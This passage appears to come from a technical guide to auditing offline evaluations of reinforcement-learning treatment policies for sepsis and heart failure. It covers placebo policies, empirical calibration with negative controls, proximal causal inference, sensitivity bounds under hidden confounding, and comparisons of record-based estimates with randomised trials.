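A placebo policy is a policy with no clinical merit that an auditor runs through the same evaluation as the policy of interest. Examples are choosing treatments at random, giving everyone the highest dose and treating nobody. Political scientists and economists run similar checks, called placebo tests. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* explains that these tests look for an association that should be absent if a study's assumptions hold.

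Gottesman and colleagues did this by also drawing their dose-difference plot for random and no-treatment policies. They got the same U shape as for the learned policy. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, applied the idea on a much larger scale. They ran more than 17,000 evaluations on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, using four-hour steps and 25 dose combinations like those of the AI Clinician. One of their rewards penalises, at every step, a high early-warning score, which measures how sick a patient looks, and subtracts a further point for death. Values closer to zero are therefore better, and the doctors' own average was −4.39.

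| Policy | Weighted importance weighting | Doubly robust estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Random doses | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| Highest doses for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| Deep Q-network | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Conservative Q-learning | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Implicit Q-learning | −5.83 | −0.51 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | −4.58 | −1.54 |

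Random dosing beat three of the four learned policies (the last four rows) under both methods, and it also beat the doctors. No intensive care specialist would accept the doubly robust estimates, which ranked giving everyone the highest doses above all but one of the learned policies and put every policy in the table, including giving no drugs, far above the doctors' average.

These results discredit the evaluations, but they do not show that hidden confounding was responsible. Poor overlap is at least as likely an explanation. The deep Q-network, which scored best under both methods, rarely chose the same doses as the doctors, with an agreement score of 0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some learned policies may also really be worse than random. A placebo policy that beats the doctors is a stronger warning sign, and Luo and colleagues give this as one of their main reasons for including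 such baselines.

An evaluation can pass a placebo test and still rank policies wrongly. In the 1,000-patient log without severity, a coin-flip policy has an estimated death rate of 30%, which matches both its true rate and the doctors' rate. The random placebo therefore doesn't expose the confounding, even though the evaluation ranks "treat all" and "treat none" backwards. The "treat none" policy does suggest a problem, because its estimated death rate is 26%, which makes it look better than the doctors. But that result is suspicious only if there is already good reason to think the treatment works. At the second hospital in the earlier example, "treat none" was the better policy because the treatment was harmful.

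Placebo policies are not a standard part of these audits. Rhee's 2026 checklist, for example, does not include them. Alif and colleagues' work on ICU-Sepsis also complicates their use, because it shows that the records barely constrain the value of a random policy.

A newer variation scrambles the records instead of the policy. *Feedback-Robust AI for Patient Knowledge Graphs* (2026) gives each patient another patient's sequence of events for a given action, fitted to the first patient's length of stay. It repeats this eight times and subtracts the average result from the real estimate. This can expose errors from timing or the estimator. But a randomly chosen partner's treatment is unrelated to how ill the first patient was, so the swap removes confounding by indication along with any real effect. If an auditor shuffled treatments among the 1,000 patients, the expected difference in mortality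 would be zero, and subtracting it would leave the misleading +8 unchanged.

### Calibrating against many controls

A single negative control may have an unusually large or small bias. *Interpreting observational studies* (Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues, 2014) uses dozens of negative controls to estimate how large the bias in a given type of study tends to be, a method known as empirical calibration.

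Their main example is whether sertraline, an antidepressant, causes bleeding in the stomach and upper gut. They copied the design of a published study and got an odds ratio of 2.2 (p < 0.001). They then ran the same analysis on drugs with no known link to such bleeding. Of the 46 with enough data, 33 (72%) appeared significantly harmful, though chance alone should make only about 5% significant in either direction.

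To calibrate the result, they assume that each control's log odds ratio $y_i$ varies around its own bias $\theta_i$ with standard error $\tau_i$, and that the biases follow a normal distribution:

$$y_i \sim N(\theta_i, \tau_i^2), \qquad \theta_i \sim N(\mu, \sigma^2)$$

They estimate $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the controls. A new estimate $y$ with standard error $\tau$ is then judged against this distribution instead of against zero:

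$$z = \frac{y - \hat\mu}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2 + \tau^2}}$$

For this design $\hat\mu$ was 0.90, so a typical harmless drug had an odds ratio of about 2.5. Sertraline's odds ratio of 2.2 was therefore unremarkable, and calibration raised its p-value to 0.71. In a second example, the tuberculosis drug isoniazid had an odds ratio of 4.0 for liver injury, which remained significant after calibration (p = 0.01).

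Some of the bleeding controls were obvious cases of confounding by indication, such as ulcer medicines and drugs for the anaemia that bleeding can cause. Dropping six of these lowered $\hat\mu$ only to 0.76, which is still an odds ratio of about 2.1. Most of the bias therefore remained without the controls that a careful reader would have rejected.

The $\hat\sigma^2$ term does not shrink as the sample grows, so a very large database no longer makes a biased estimate look certain. Schuemie, Hripcsak and colleagues (2018) extend the method to confidence intervals in *Empirical confidence interval calibration for population-level effect estimation studies*. The extension also requires positive controls, which have a known nonzero effect, and they create these by modifying negative controls. Their calibrated 95% intervals contained the true effect 95% of the time.

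Empirical calibration depends on the controls having the same distribution of biases as the question of interest. Schuemie and colleagues say that the last digit of a postcode would be a poor control in nutrition research, because its bias would be zero. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (Hwang, Quiroz and Gallego, 2022) gives the example of ingrown nails, a control outcome used in a comparison of two blood thinners. Neither drug causes ingrown nails, but it is much less clear that the reasons for choosing a blood thinner also predict them. Bots and colleagues warn that if the controls do not represent the relevant bias, calibrated p-values are no more reliable than ordinary ones. Calibration also makes it easier to miss real effects.

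Newer methods make more use of imperfect controls. Zhang (2025), in *The Fine Art of Tolerance*, adapts p-value calibration to sets of controls that are only partly valid. *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data* (2026) combines an experiment with observational studies and shows that negative controls let the observational studies improve the estimate, again provided that their biases come from the same distribution.

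An auditor could repeat the evaluation of an AI policy with many outcomes that the policy cannot affect and check how far the estimated differences are from zero. Finding enough of these outcomes is difficult. An intensive care log may contain hundreds of variables, but treatment can affect nearly everything measured after it starts.

### Using two proxies

Proximal causal inference treats negative controls as proxies (imperfect measurements) for the hidden confounder. With two suitable proxies, it can estimate how strongly the confounder affects the outcome without assuming that the confounder affects the negative control equally.

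Suppose the log contains the weak version of the earlier stay and also records who arrived by ambulance. 60% of severe patients and 20% of mild patients did. Assume that arriving by ambulance does not affect survival and that, among equally ill patients, it is unrelated to treatment and to the earlier stay.

| Group | Patients | Died | Had an earlier stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, ambulance | 260 | 37.7% | 23.8% |
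| Treated, no ambulance | 240 | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Untreated, ambulance | 140 | 32.9% | 16.4% |
| Untreated, no ambulance | 360 | 23.3% | 11.7% |

Among treated patients, those who came by ambulance have a death rate 7.7 points higher and an earlier-stay rate 3.8 points higher. Both differences exist only because the ambulance group is sicker, so severity must affect deaths twice as strongly as it affects earlier stays. That is the fact missing from the simple subtraction. The same two-to-one ratio appears among untreated patients, and the four rows fit two equations exactly:

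$$\text{treated: } \text{death rate} = 2 \times \text{stay rate} - 10\%$$

$$\text{untreated: } \text{death rate} = 2 \times \text{stay rate}$$

In the whole population, 17.5% had an earlier stay. With that figure, the equations give a death rate of 25% for "treat all" and 35% for "treat none". Both rates are correct, even though severity is missing from the log and the earlier stay is the negative control that failed before.

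Statisticians call an equation of this kind a confounding bridge. In general it is a function $h$ of the outcome-side proxy $Z$, found by using the other proxy $B$:

$$E[\,Y - h(Z) \mid A=a,\, B\,] = 0, \qquad E[Y(a)] = E[h(Z)]$$

The method needs much more data than the table suggests. With 500 treated patients, the 3.8-point difference in earlier stays has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so the estimated ratio could be almost anything. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the difference would take roughly 90,000 patients.

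The method also needs proxies that are linked to each other only through severity. Suppose the proxies are a recent stay in intensive care and arrival by ambulance, and people with a recent stay are quicker to call an ambulance. Among severe patients, 80% of those with a recent stay and 53% of the others come by ambulance. Among mild patients, the figures are 40% and 18%. The overall shares are still 60% for severe patients and 20% for mild patients, but the proxies are no longer linked only through severity. The same calculation then makes the treatment appear to raise mortality by four percentage points.

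Two yes-or-no proxies cannot adjust for a confounder with more than two levels, and real severity has many. Adding proxies helps, but each new one must also meet the independence conditions. Penning de Vries and Groenwold simulated violations of these conditions and found that the proximal estimate was sometimes considerably more biased than one that ignored hidden confounding.

### Proximal methods for repeated decisions

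During a hospital stay, earlier measurements can serve as some of the proxies. Bennett and Kallus (2023) treat the patient's true condition as a hidden state that changes over time and that doctors partly perceive. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they use earlier clinical observations as the treatment-side proxy and current ones as the outcome-side proxy. The survey reports that their estimator ranked policies correctly in 82% to 100% of test cases in which ordinary methods failed.

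Li, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Actions Under Unmeasured Confounding*, allow doctors to act on both the recorded and the hidden parts of a patient's condition, and allow doses to take any value. Their method resembles fitted Q-evaluation. Let $O_t$ be the recorded state, $W_t$ the outcome-side proxy, $A_t$ the action and $R_t$ the reward. They look for a function $Q$ that satisfies

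$$E\big[\,Q(O_t,W_t,A_t) - R_t - \gamma V(O_{t+1},W_{t+1}) \,\big|\, O_{t-1},A_{t-1},O_t,A_t\,\big] = 0$$

where $V$ is the average of $Q$ over the actions the evaluated policy would take. Ordinary fitted Q-evaluation also tries to make the prediction error average zero for each current state and action. Here the error has to average zero for every previous state and action as well, so the previous step does the job that the ambulance did in the example.

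This works only if the previous step contains enough information about the hidden condition and affects the current reward and proxy only through the patient's current condition. The proxy $W_t$ must also be unrelated to the treatment among patients in the same true condition. Li and colleagues suggest the choice of doctor or hospital as a possible $W_t$ in healthcare, but this seems a poor proxy. Some doctors prescribe more readily than others, so the doctor would be related to the treatment even among equally ill patients. Li and colleagues applied the method to real data on German families, aiming to improve long-term relationship satisfaction.

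Researchers have since extended the approach beyond scoring a fixed policy. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) learns a model of the environment, using proxies to recover the expected reward when a hidden context affects the logged actions. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, policies that used a proxy outperformed those that did not in three simulated tasks, and their advantage grew with the strength of the confounding. But those policies took the proxy directly as an input, and the proxy had little noise. With a proxy as noisy as the earlier intensive care stay, the same step would have removed only 1.5 of the 18 points of bias.

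## Calculating how much hidden confounding would overturn the result

Negative controls can reveal a hidden confounder, but they rarely show how far it has moved the estimate. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst supposes that a confounder of a given strength exists, works out the best and worst values the policy could then have, and raises the strength until the conclusion no longer holds. Someone who knows how the doctors made their decisions can then judge whether a confounder that strong is plausible.

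According to *Partial Identification of Causal Effects for Endogenous Continuous Treatments* (2025), the first known formal analysis of this kind concerned smoking. The statistician R. A. Fisher had suggested that some unmeasured factor might explain the link with lung cancer. In 1959, Cornfield and colleagues calculated that such a factor would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which seemed implausible.

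### From Rosenbaum's model to Λ

Rosenbaum's model compares two patients whose records are identical but who differ in some hidden factor $u$. It assumes that their odds of treatment (the probability of treatment divided by the probability of no treatment) differ by a factor of at most Γ. The marginal sensitivity model, which Tan proposed in 2006, instead compares each patient with the average for everyone who has the same record:

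$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \le \frac{\pi_b(a \mid x,u)\,/\,(1-\pi_b(a \mid x,u))}{\pi_b(a \mid x)\,/\,(1-\pi_b(a \mid x))} \le \Lambda$$

The log gives the propensity in the denominator, $\pi_b(a \mid x)$, but not the one in the numerator. If Λ = 1, the two propensities are equal and there is no hidden confounding.

In the example of 1,000 patients, suppose again that the log omits severity. Doctors treated 80% of severe patients (odds of 4) and 20% of mild ones (odds of 1/4), and the recorded propensity is 50% (odds of 1). Λ is therefore 4, but Rosenbaum's Γ is 4 divided by 1/4, or 16. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, notes that Rosenbaum's parameter grows roughly as the square of Tan's Λ. Many papers also write Γ for the parameter called Λ here, so "robust up to 4" can refer to very different amounts of confounding.

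Neither model limits how strongly the hidden factor affects the outcome. It could decide entirely who lives and who dies.

### Bounds for the thousand patients

A treated patient's importance weight is one divided by the propensity, which equals 1 + 1/odds. The recorded odds of treatment are 1, so the true odds lie between 1/Λ and Λ, and each weight lies between 1 + 1/Λ and 1 + Λ. The weights in each arm must also sum to 1,000, because each arm's 500 patients represent the whole population of 1,000.

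With Λ = 4, the weights run from 1.25 to 5. The log has 170 deaths and 330 survivors among the treated. The estimated death rate under "treat all" is lowest if every death has the minimum weight, which gives 170 × 1.25 = 212.5 deaths per 1,000, or 21.25%. It is highest if every survivor has the minimum weight. The survivors then account for 330 × 1.25 = 412.5 patients per 1,000, which leaves 587.5 deaths, or 58.75%. Without the rule that the weights sum to 1,000, each death could have a weight of 5 and the upper limit would be 85%.

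The untreated arm has 130 deaths and 370 survivors. By the same steps, the death rate under "treat none" is between 162.5 (130 × 1.25) and 537.5 (1,000 − 370 × 1.25) per 1,000.

| Λ | Deaths under "treat all" | Deaths under "treat none" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 26% |
| 1.2 | 31.2% to 37.4% | 23.8% to 28.6% |
| 1.31 | 30% to 39.2% | 22.9% to 30% |
| 2 | 25.5% to 50.5% | 19.5% to 39% |
| 4 | 21.25% to 58.75% | 16.25% to 53.75% |
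| No limit | 17% to 67% | 13% to 63% |

For small Λ, the upper limit for "treat none" comes from giving every death the maximum weight, 130 × (1 + Λ), because the survivors can still absorb the rest of the 1,000. The two intervals first touch when this equals the lower limit for "treat all":

$$170\left(1+\frac{1}{\Lambda}\right) = 130\,(1+\Lambda) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Lambda = \frac{170}{130} \approx 1.31$$

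At that point both death rates could be 30%. A Λ of 1.31 means that a hidden factor moves the chance of treatment from 50% to somewhere between 43% and 57%. Doctors who respond to severity at all will easily cause a shift that large, so the result gives very little reason to believe that "treat none" is better.

These bounds are sharp, meaning that no narrower interval is valid without further assumptions. Suppose half the patients are of type H, whom doctors treat 80% of the time, and half are of type L, whom they treat 20% of the time. With treatment, 42.5% of type H and none of type L die. Without it, all of type H and 7.5% of type L die. This hospital would produce the same log, and treating everyone instead of no one would lower mortality from 53.75% to 21.25%. At the opposite extreme, treating everyone at another hospital with the same log could raise mortality from 16.25% to 58.75%.

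The interval is sure to contain the true value only if Λ is large enough. An auditor who chose 1.5 would get 28.3% to 42.5% for "treat all", whose true value is 25%, and 21.7% to 32.5% for "treat none", whose true value is 35%. Both intervals miss the true value, but they overlap, so the auditor would at least decline to rank the policies.

The same amount of hidden confounding also produces a wider interval where doctors rarely took the action. Suppose 34% of treated patients die and Λ is 2. The death rate under "treat all" then lies between 32.3% and 37.3% if doctors treated 90% of patients, and between 18.7% and 63.7% if they treated 10%. All of these intervals leave out sampling error, which would widen them.

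### E-values

The E-value summarises the same kind of calculation in one number, but it limits the confounder's link with the outcome as well as with the treatment. Suppose a hidden factor is $R_T$ times as common among treated patients as among untreated ones, and multiplies the risk of death by at most $R_Y$. Ding and VanderWeele showed that it can distort the risk ratio by a factor of at most

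$$\frac{R_T R_Y}{R_T + R_Y - 1}$$

Setting both strengths equal to $E$ and the distortion equal to the observed risk ratio, RR, gives $E^2 = RR\,(2E-1)$. The solution is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

For the 1,000 patients, the RR is 34/26, or about 1.31, which gives an E-value of 1.94. Severe illness is four times as common among the treated (80% against 20%) and multiplies the risk of death by 2.5 without treatment and by 4 with it, so it is more than strong enough to explain away the result. VanderWeele and Ding also apply the formula to the confidence limit nearer to 1, which is 1.08 here and gives an E-value of only 1.37.

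The 1.31 from the Λ analysis and the 1.94 come from the same log. If $R_Y$ has no limit, the distortion can reach $R_T$, so a hidden factor 1.31 times as common among the treated would be enough to overturn the result. Cornfield reasoned the same way about smoking.

For a protective effect, the analyst inverts the risk ratio before calculating the E-value. The OVISS result corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.88, so its E-value is about 1.5, or 1.3 for the end of the interval nearer to 1. These figures are rough because OVISS compared hours, not patients. But draining an abscess early could plausibly be associated that strongly with both good vasopressor timing and survival.

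An E-value is easy to calculate and easy to misuse. It must be calculated from a real risk ratio, and the stroke study's 18.37 was not. It also doesn't show which confounders exist. An E-value of 1.94 might be reassuring for a choice between two similar statins, but not for a drug that doctors reserve for patients who are getting worse.

### Judging a plausible Λ

The analyst cannot estimate Λ from the data but can estimate how strongly the measured covariates affected treatment. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023) explain the usual method in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*. The analyst estimates each patient's propensity from the full record, estimates it again without one covariate, and divides one set of odds by the other. If smoking status is the strongest covariate, with a ratio of 3, the analyst may argue that no hidden factor is likely to affect treatment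 more than smoking does and set Λ to 3.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou did this with sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. The 90th percentile of the ratios was 1.42 and the 99th was 2.48. The choice between them could easily decide whether a policy passes, and Λ is supposed to be a maximum rather than a percentile.

The comparison with measured covariates has more basic problems too:

- A hidden factor can be stronger than anything in the record. A doctor's overall impression of a patient may well affect treatment more than any single blood test.
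- Related covariates conceal each other's importance. If a log recorded severity twice, removing one copy would leave the propensities unchanged and suggest a Λ of 1.
- The right Λ depends on what else is in the record, and it can rise when the record improves.

The 1,000 patients illustrate the last problem. Suppose the log records whether each patient had an earlier intensive care stay, as 40% of severe and 10% of mild patients did. Doctors treated 68% of patients with an earlier stay and 44% of the others, so removing that covariate changes the odds of treatment by a factor of up to 2.1. Omitting severity from a log without the stay changes them by a factor of 4. If the log includes the stay, the factor for severity rises to 8.5, because a mild patient with an earlier stay has a recorded propensity of 68% but a true one of 20%. Few patients are in that group, but the model's limit has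 to hold for every patient.

I would therefore report the Λ at which the conclusion fails, here 1.31, and use the measured covariates only as a rough guide to how strong hidden confounding might be. If the effect of ordinary covariates exceeds that value, the result is fragile, and if none do, that is mildly encouraging. Namkoong and colleagues recommend asking the doctors who made the decisions, since they may know what information they used.

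### Why sequences are harder

Errors in the weights multiply when a policy makes several decisions. If each decision's weight can be wrong by a factor of 1.2, the weight for ten decisions can be wrong by a factor of $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2. An estimated death rate of 20% then becomes a range of 3% to 87%.

The size of the error depends on whether the hidden factor lasts. In the earlier coin-flip example, where the actions have no effect, one hidden flip influenced all ten decisions. Λ was only 1.22, but the estimate for "always treat" was 88% instead of 50%. Now suppose that a new flip each day decides whether the patient does well that day and slightly influences only that day's treatment. Among patients treated every day, 55% do well on any given day, so the estimated share of good days is 55%. Λ is still 1.22, but the error is 5 percentage points instead of 38.

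Most methods for sequences therefore restrict when the confounder acts, how long it lasts, or both.

### Confounding in a single decision

Namkoong and colleagues assume that hidden confounding affects one known decision, such as whether to give antibiotics when a patient with suspected sepsis arrives. They assume that staff then follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements.

A naive lower bound multiplies good outcomes by 1/Γ and bad ones by Γ, where Γ is Rosenbaum's parameter. Like the 85% limit above, it ignores the rule that the weights must average out. Namkoong and colleagues get a tighter bound by fitting a deliberately pessimistic regression for each action at the confounded decision, using the loss

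$$\ell_\Gamma(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Gamma \min(z,0)^2 + \max(z,0)^2\right)$$

where $z$ is the outcome, weighted for later decisions, minus the prediction. A prediction that is too high costs Γ times as much as one that is equally far too low, so the fitted values settle below the average. The method uses these pessimistic values for patients who did not receive the action and the observed outcomes for those who did.

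They tested it on a sepsis simulator with 1,440 states, eight combinations of treatments and up to five decisions. Three policies differed only in the first decision: one gave antibiotics, one withheld them, and one chose optimally. Giving antibiotics was truly better than withholding them, but confounding exaggerated the advantage. With Γ = 2, the lower bound for giving antibiotics was still above the upper bound for withholding them. When the confounding in the data was much stronger (Γ = 5), the conclusion held up to an assumed Γ of 5.6. The naive bounds stopped supporting it at 1.75.

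A second simulation used data from a randomised trial of children with autism who speak very little. An adaptive policy began with language therapy and added a speech device after 12 weeks for children who responded slowly. The alternative policy used the device throughout. The simulated clinicians tended to give the scarce devices to children they expected to benefit, which made the adaptive policy look better than it was. In one version, the adaptive policy was worse, but ordinary off-policy evaluation ranked it higher. The new bounds showed that confounding of Γ = 2 could explain its entire apparent advantage. In another version, the adaptive policy was better, and the bounds confirmed this up to Γ = 4.2.

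These are good results for problems that match the assumption, as the simulations were designed to do. The assumption is hard to defend for a policy that adjusts vasopressors every four hours, because doctors keep looking at the patient after the first dose. Extending the method to even a handful of confounded decisions creates an optimisation problem that the researchers could not solve with the same technique. They also found that poor overlap became a problem beyond about ten steps.

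### Confounders that do not last

In *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Kallus and Zhou (2020) avoid multiplying weights over a whole history. For a process that runs indefinitely, they weight each state by how often the evaluated policy would visit it relative to the logging policy. In the long run, a state's weight must equal the average weight of the states that lead to it, adjusted for the difference between the policies. Hidden confounding makes that adjustment uncertain by an amount that depends on Λ. Kallus and Zhou then find the weights that satisfy this condition and give the lowest or highest average reward.

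This works only if the ratio of visits to a state is the same for every value of the hidden factor. Kallus and Zhou say it is, both for a factor drawn afresh at each step and for a permanent one such as socioeconomic status. I don't think the second claim holds in general. Suppose doctors treat frail patients almost exactly as the evaluated policy would and treat everyone else quite differently. The ratio is then close to 1 in every state for frail patients but not for the others. Bruns-Smith and Zhou later list permanent factors among those that can violate the assumption, unless the record contains good proxies for them.

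Bruns-Smith studies finite sequences and assumes that the hidden factor is drawn anew each period. Confounding then distorts only the step from one recorded state to the next, so the worst case can be computed one step at a time, as in fitted Q-evaluation. A second parameter, Δ, can limit how much the hidden factor changes the odds of the next state. If an expert can justify such a limit, it narrows the bounds considerably.

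Bruns-Smith compared the two approaches on four small test problems, with confounding only in the first decision, to show how much the assumption matters. Higher values are better. The last column comes from the main experiments.

| Test problem | Estimate ignoring confounding | Lower bound, Namkoong and colleagues | Lower bound, Bruns-Smith | Logging policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
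| Graph | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.40 | −0.18 |
| Mountain car | −15.69 | −64.50 | −15.96 | −18.19 |
| Gridworld | −0.36 | −2.39 | −0.41 | −0.50 |

Bruns-Smith's lower bound is above the logging policy's value in three of the four problems, while Namkoong and colleagues' lower bound is above it in one. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the two methods measure confounding differently and Bruns-Smith's can also use Δ. But when Bruns-Smith gave both methods the same numerical parameter, Namkoong and colleagues' bounds were still unusable for the last two problems.

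However, hidden confounders in medicine usually persist over time. Bruns-Smith gives the example of undocumented chronic illness. An interval that is narrow because it assumes confounders are drawn anew at each time step does not account for a lasting condition such as unrecorded heart failure.

Bruns-Smith and Zhou relax the assumption slightly by letting the hidden factor depend on the recorded state, and on a few earlier states if the analyst adds them. As a partial check, they test whether older history improves predictions of the next state beyond what the current state and action provide. If it doesn't, then under some technical conditions no hidden factor is carrying information forward. In the MIMIC-III sepsis data, adding the previous state improved predictions at 13 of 17 time points, and adding the one before it improved them at 8 of 16. A third added little, so they included two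 earlier states. But including more history makes overlap worse, and failing to find an improvement does not prove that there is none.

Their method also has a simple formula for the worst case at each step. For an outcome where higher is worse, it is

$$\alpha \times \text{average outcome} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{average of the worst } \tfrac{1}{1+\Lambda}, \qquad \alpha = \pi_b + \frac{1-\pi_b}{\Lambda}$$

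For "treat all" with Λ = 4, α is 0.625. In the treated arm, 34% died, so everyone in the worst fifth died. The formula gives 0.625 × 34% + 0.375 × 100% = 58.75%, the same upper limit as before. For a sequence, the analyst uses this mixture instead of the ordinary average at each backward step of fitted Q-evaluation.

### Sharper bounds

With more than two actions, this step-by-step calculation can be too pessimistic because it finds the worst case for each action separately, and together those worst cases may require propensities that do not sum to one. This problem arises with the 25 dose combinations in the usual sepsis data.

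Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, derive sharp bounds on a policy's value for any number of discrete treatments, but only for a single decision. Their estimator also makes the best possible use of the data in large samples. In simulations, they learned policies by optimising the worst case and measured the improvement over random treatment. With Λ = 2, the improvement was 1.12 for their learner and 1.30 for an ordinary doubly robust learner. With Λ = 6, theirs fell to 0.89 and the ordinary learner's to 0.18.

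Another test used data from the International Stroke Trial, which had randomised its patients. The researchers added confounding by deleting some patients according to their blood pressure and then hiding that variable. Their method produced the best policy when its sensitivity parameter, Λ, was set to 24. But the deletions removed 60% of certain groups, which, with four trial arms of about equal size, corresponds to a Λ of at most about 3. The setting that produces the best policy is therefore not an estimate of how much confounding there is.

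*Sensitivity models and bounds under sequential unmeasured confounding in longitudinal studies* (2023) derives bounds for several decisions that allow hidden factors to persist, with separate limits on confounding in each period. Some of the bounds are sharp and others conservative, depending on the model. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) gives sharp bounds over several time points for policies that shift the odds of treatment instead of fixing the treatment for everyone. It applies the analysis to whether being a victim of crime affects later offending.

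Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, do not use Λ. They assume that each hidden factor, such as a brief flare of symptoms, affects only one treatment and the state that follows it. They place no limit on the factor's strength, and prove that their bounds are sharp for any finite number of decisions. For a single decision, this gives the last row of the table for the 1,000 patients, with intervals 50 points wide. The intervals can be much wider for longer sequences. If doctors agree with the policy half the time at each of ten steps, and a patient could die or recover at any of them, the interval for survival runs from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Ruling out impossible changes of state would narrow it. Alvarez and Ferrando treat the distribution of the data as known, so analysts with a finite log still need a way to account for sampling error.

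Outside information, such as an instrument, can also narrow the bounds. An instrument affects which treatment people get, affects the outcome only through that treatment, and is unrelated to the hidden confounders. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) combines an instrument with a limit on Λ. It applies the method to the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment to study how Medicaid coverage affects emergency department visits. The instrument there is a lottery that offered some people the chance to apply for Medicaid, and hospital logs seldom contain one as good.

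### Which bounds an auditor can use

| Method | What it assumes about the hidden factor | When its bounds are likely to be too wide or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Hess and colleagues | It affects a single decision of limited sensitivity Λ | Λ is large, or doctors rarely took the action |
| Namkoong and colleagues | It affects one known decision in a sequence | Overlap is poor, or other decisions are confounded too |
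| Kallus and Zhou | It does not change the ratio of visits to a state | The process ends soon, or the factor is permanent |
| Bruns-Smith | It is drawn afresh each period | The sequence is long, or the factor persists |
| Bruns-Smith and Zhou | Recorded states carry all of its memory | There are many actions, or the record has poor proxies |
| Alvarez and Ferrando | It acts within one stage, with any strength | Doctors often disagree with the policy |

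Bounds that are too wide are safer than narrow bounds that rest on a false assumption, because the reader can at least see the uncertainty. For a sepsis policy with 25 possible doses every four hours for three days, I don't see a method here that would give a narrow interval on believable assumptions. An auditor can learn more from a smaller question, such as whether to start vasopressors within six hours of shock. This involves one main decision, so the auditor can calculate the Λ at which the answer changes and ask intensive care doctors whether what they see at the bedside could shift their odds of treating by that much.

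## Comparing offline estimates with randomised trials

The bounds in the previous section depend on someone's judgement of how strong hidden confounding could be. If a randomised trial has already answered the same question, an auditor can compare its result with the estimate from the records. Researchers have done this for about a hundred medical trials and several hundred advertising campaigns.

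### Beta-blockers and digoxin in heart failure

*Evaluating bias in target trial emulation for heart failure* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses two drugs that trials had already tested in patients whose hearts pump weakly. Beta-blockers reduce deaths in these patients, while digoxin leaves the death rate about the same and so serves as a negative control.

The data came from British general practices, linked to hospital and death records. For each month over five years, the researchers found the eligible patients who had not taken the drug in the past year. They compared those who started it that month with those who did not, and counted deaths over the next two years. In total, 8,076 patients started beta-blockers and 4,377 started digoxin. The comparison groups were far larger, partly because patients could re-enter in later months.

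They adjusted for confounding in four ways. The first was matching, which pairs each starter with a non-starter who has a similar propensity. The second was importance weighting, and the third was targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE), which is doubly robust. These three used 39 chosen variables. The fourth also used TMLE, but with predictions from a Transformer (the kind of neural network behind language models) that took each patient's whole earlier record as input.

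| Estimate | Beta-blockers | Digoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 0.69 (0.54 to 0.88) | 0.99 (0.91 to 1.07) |
| Records, no adjustment | 1.13 (1.06 to 1.21) | 2.05 (1.92 to 2.20) |
| Matching | 1.03 (0.93 to 1.13) | 1.29 (1.17 to 1.43) |
| Importance weighting | 1.18 (1.08 to 1.28) | 2.30 (2.04 to 2.60) |
| TMLE | 1.06 (1.02 to 1.11) | 1.28 (1.25 to 1.30) |
| Transformer | 1.16 (1.03 to 1.28) | 1.44 (1.30 to 1.59) |

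A figure below 1 means fewer deaths with the drug. None of the eight adjusted intervals overlaps the trial's interval. A health service that trusted these estimates would see no reason to prescribe a drug that cuts deaths by almost a third. At best, adjustment removed about a fifth of the bias for beta-blockers and two-thirds for digoxin, measured on a log scale. Importance weighting gave worse estimates than no adjustment. This doesn't show that matching is better in general, because the methods estimate effects for slightly different groups of patients.

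The records lacked much of what a cardiologist would want to know. The standard grading of heart failure symptoms was missing for over 95% of patients, and heart rate was missing for more than half. Fan and colleagues had expected other entries to serve as proxies for severity, but evidently these were not adequate.

Another weakness of the design is that a patient who started the drug a month later still counted as a non-starter in the earlier comparison. This pulls the ratio towards 1, so it cannot explain why a life-saving drug and a neutral one both looked harmful.

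### Why the same methods worked on simulated data

Fan and colleagues also tested the methods on semi-synthetic data. They kept the real characteristics of the beta-blocker patients but simulated the treatment decisions and deaths, so they knew the true ratio was 0.61. Five diagnoses, such as diabetes and chronic lung disease, affected both treatment and death. Without adjustment, the ratio was 1.20. With all five diagnoses included, the four methods gave ratios between 0.61 and 0.66.

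The simulated confounding inflated the unadjusted ratio by a factor of 2.0, compared with 1.6 in the real data. The methods still succeeded on the simulated data because every confounder was in the record.

The researchers removed two of the diagnoses from the other methods' lists of variables, but the Transformer could still read them in the patient's record. Importance weighting then gave 0.78 and TMLE gave 0.75, while the Transformer still gave 0.64. This result doesn't show that the Transformer can cope with hidden confounding, because the simulation never tested it on a confounder that was hidden from it.

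A simulation like this can expose a faulty program or an unsuitable estimator, but it cannot show whether a real log contains the reasons for the decisions, because the researchers choose the reasons in the simulation themselves. To learn how a method fails when a confounder is missing, they would have to delete one from the entire record, as Hess and colleagues did with blood pressure in the stroke trial data.

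### Comparing users with non-users

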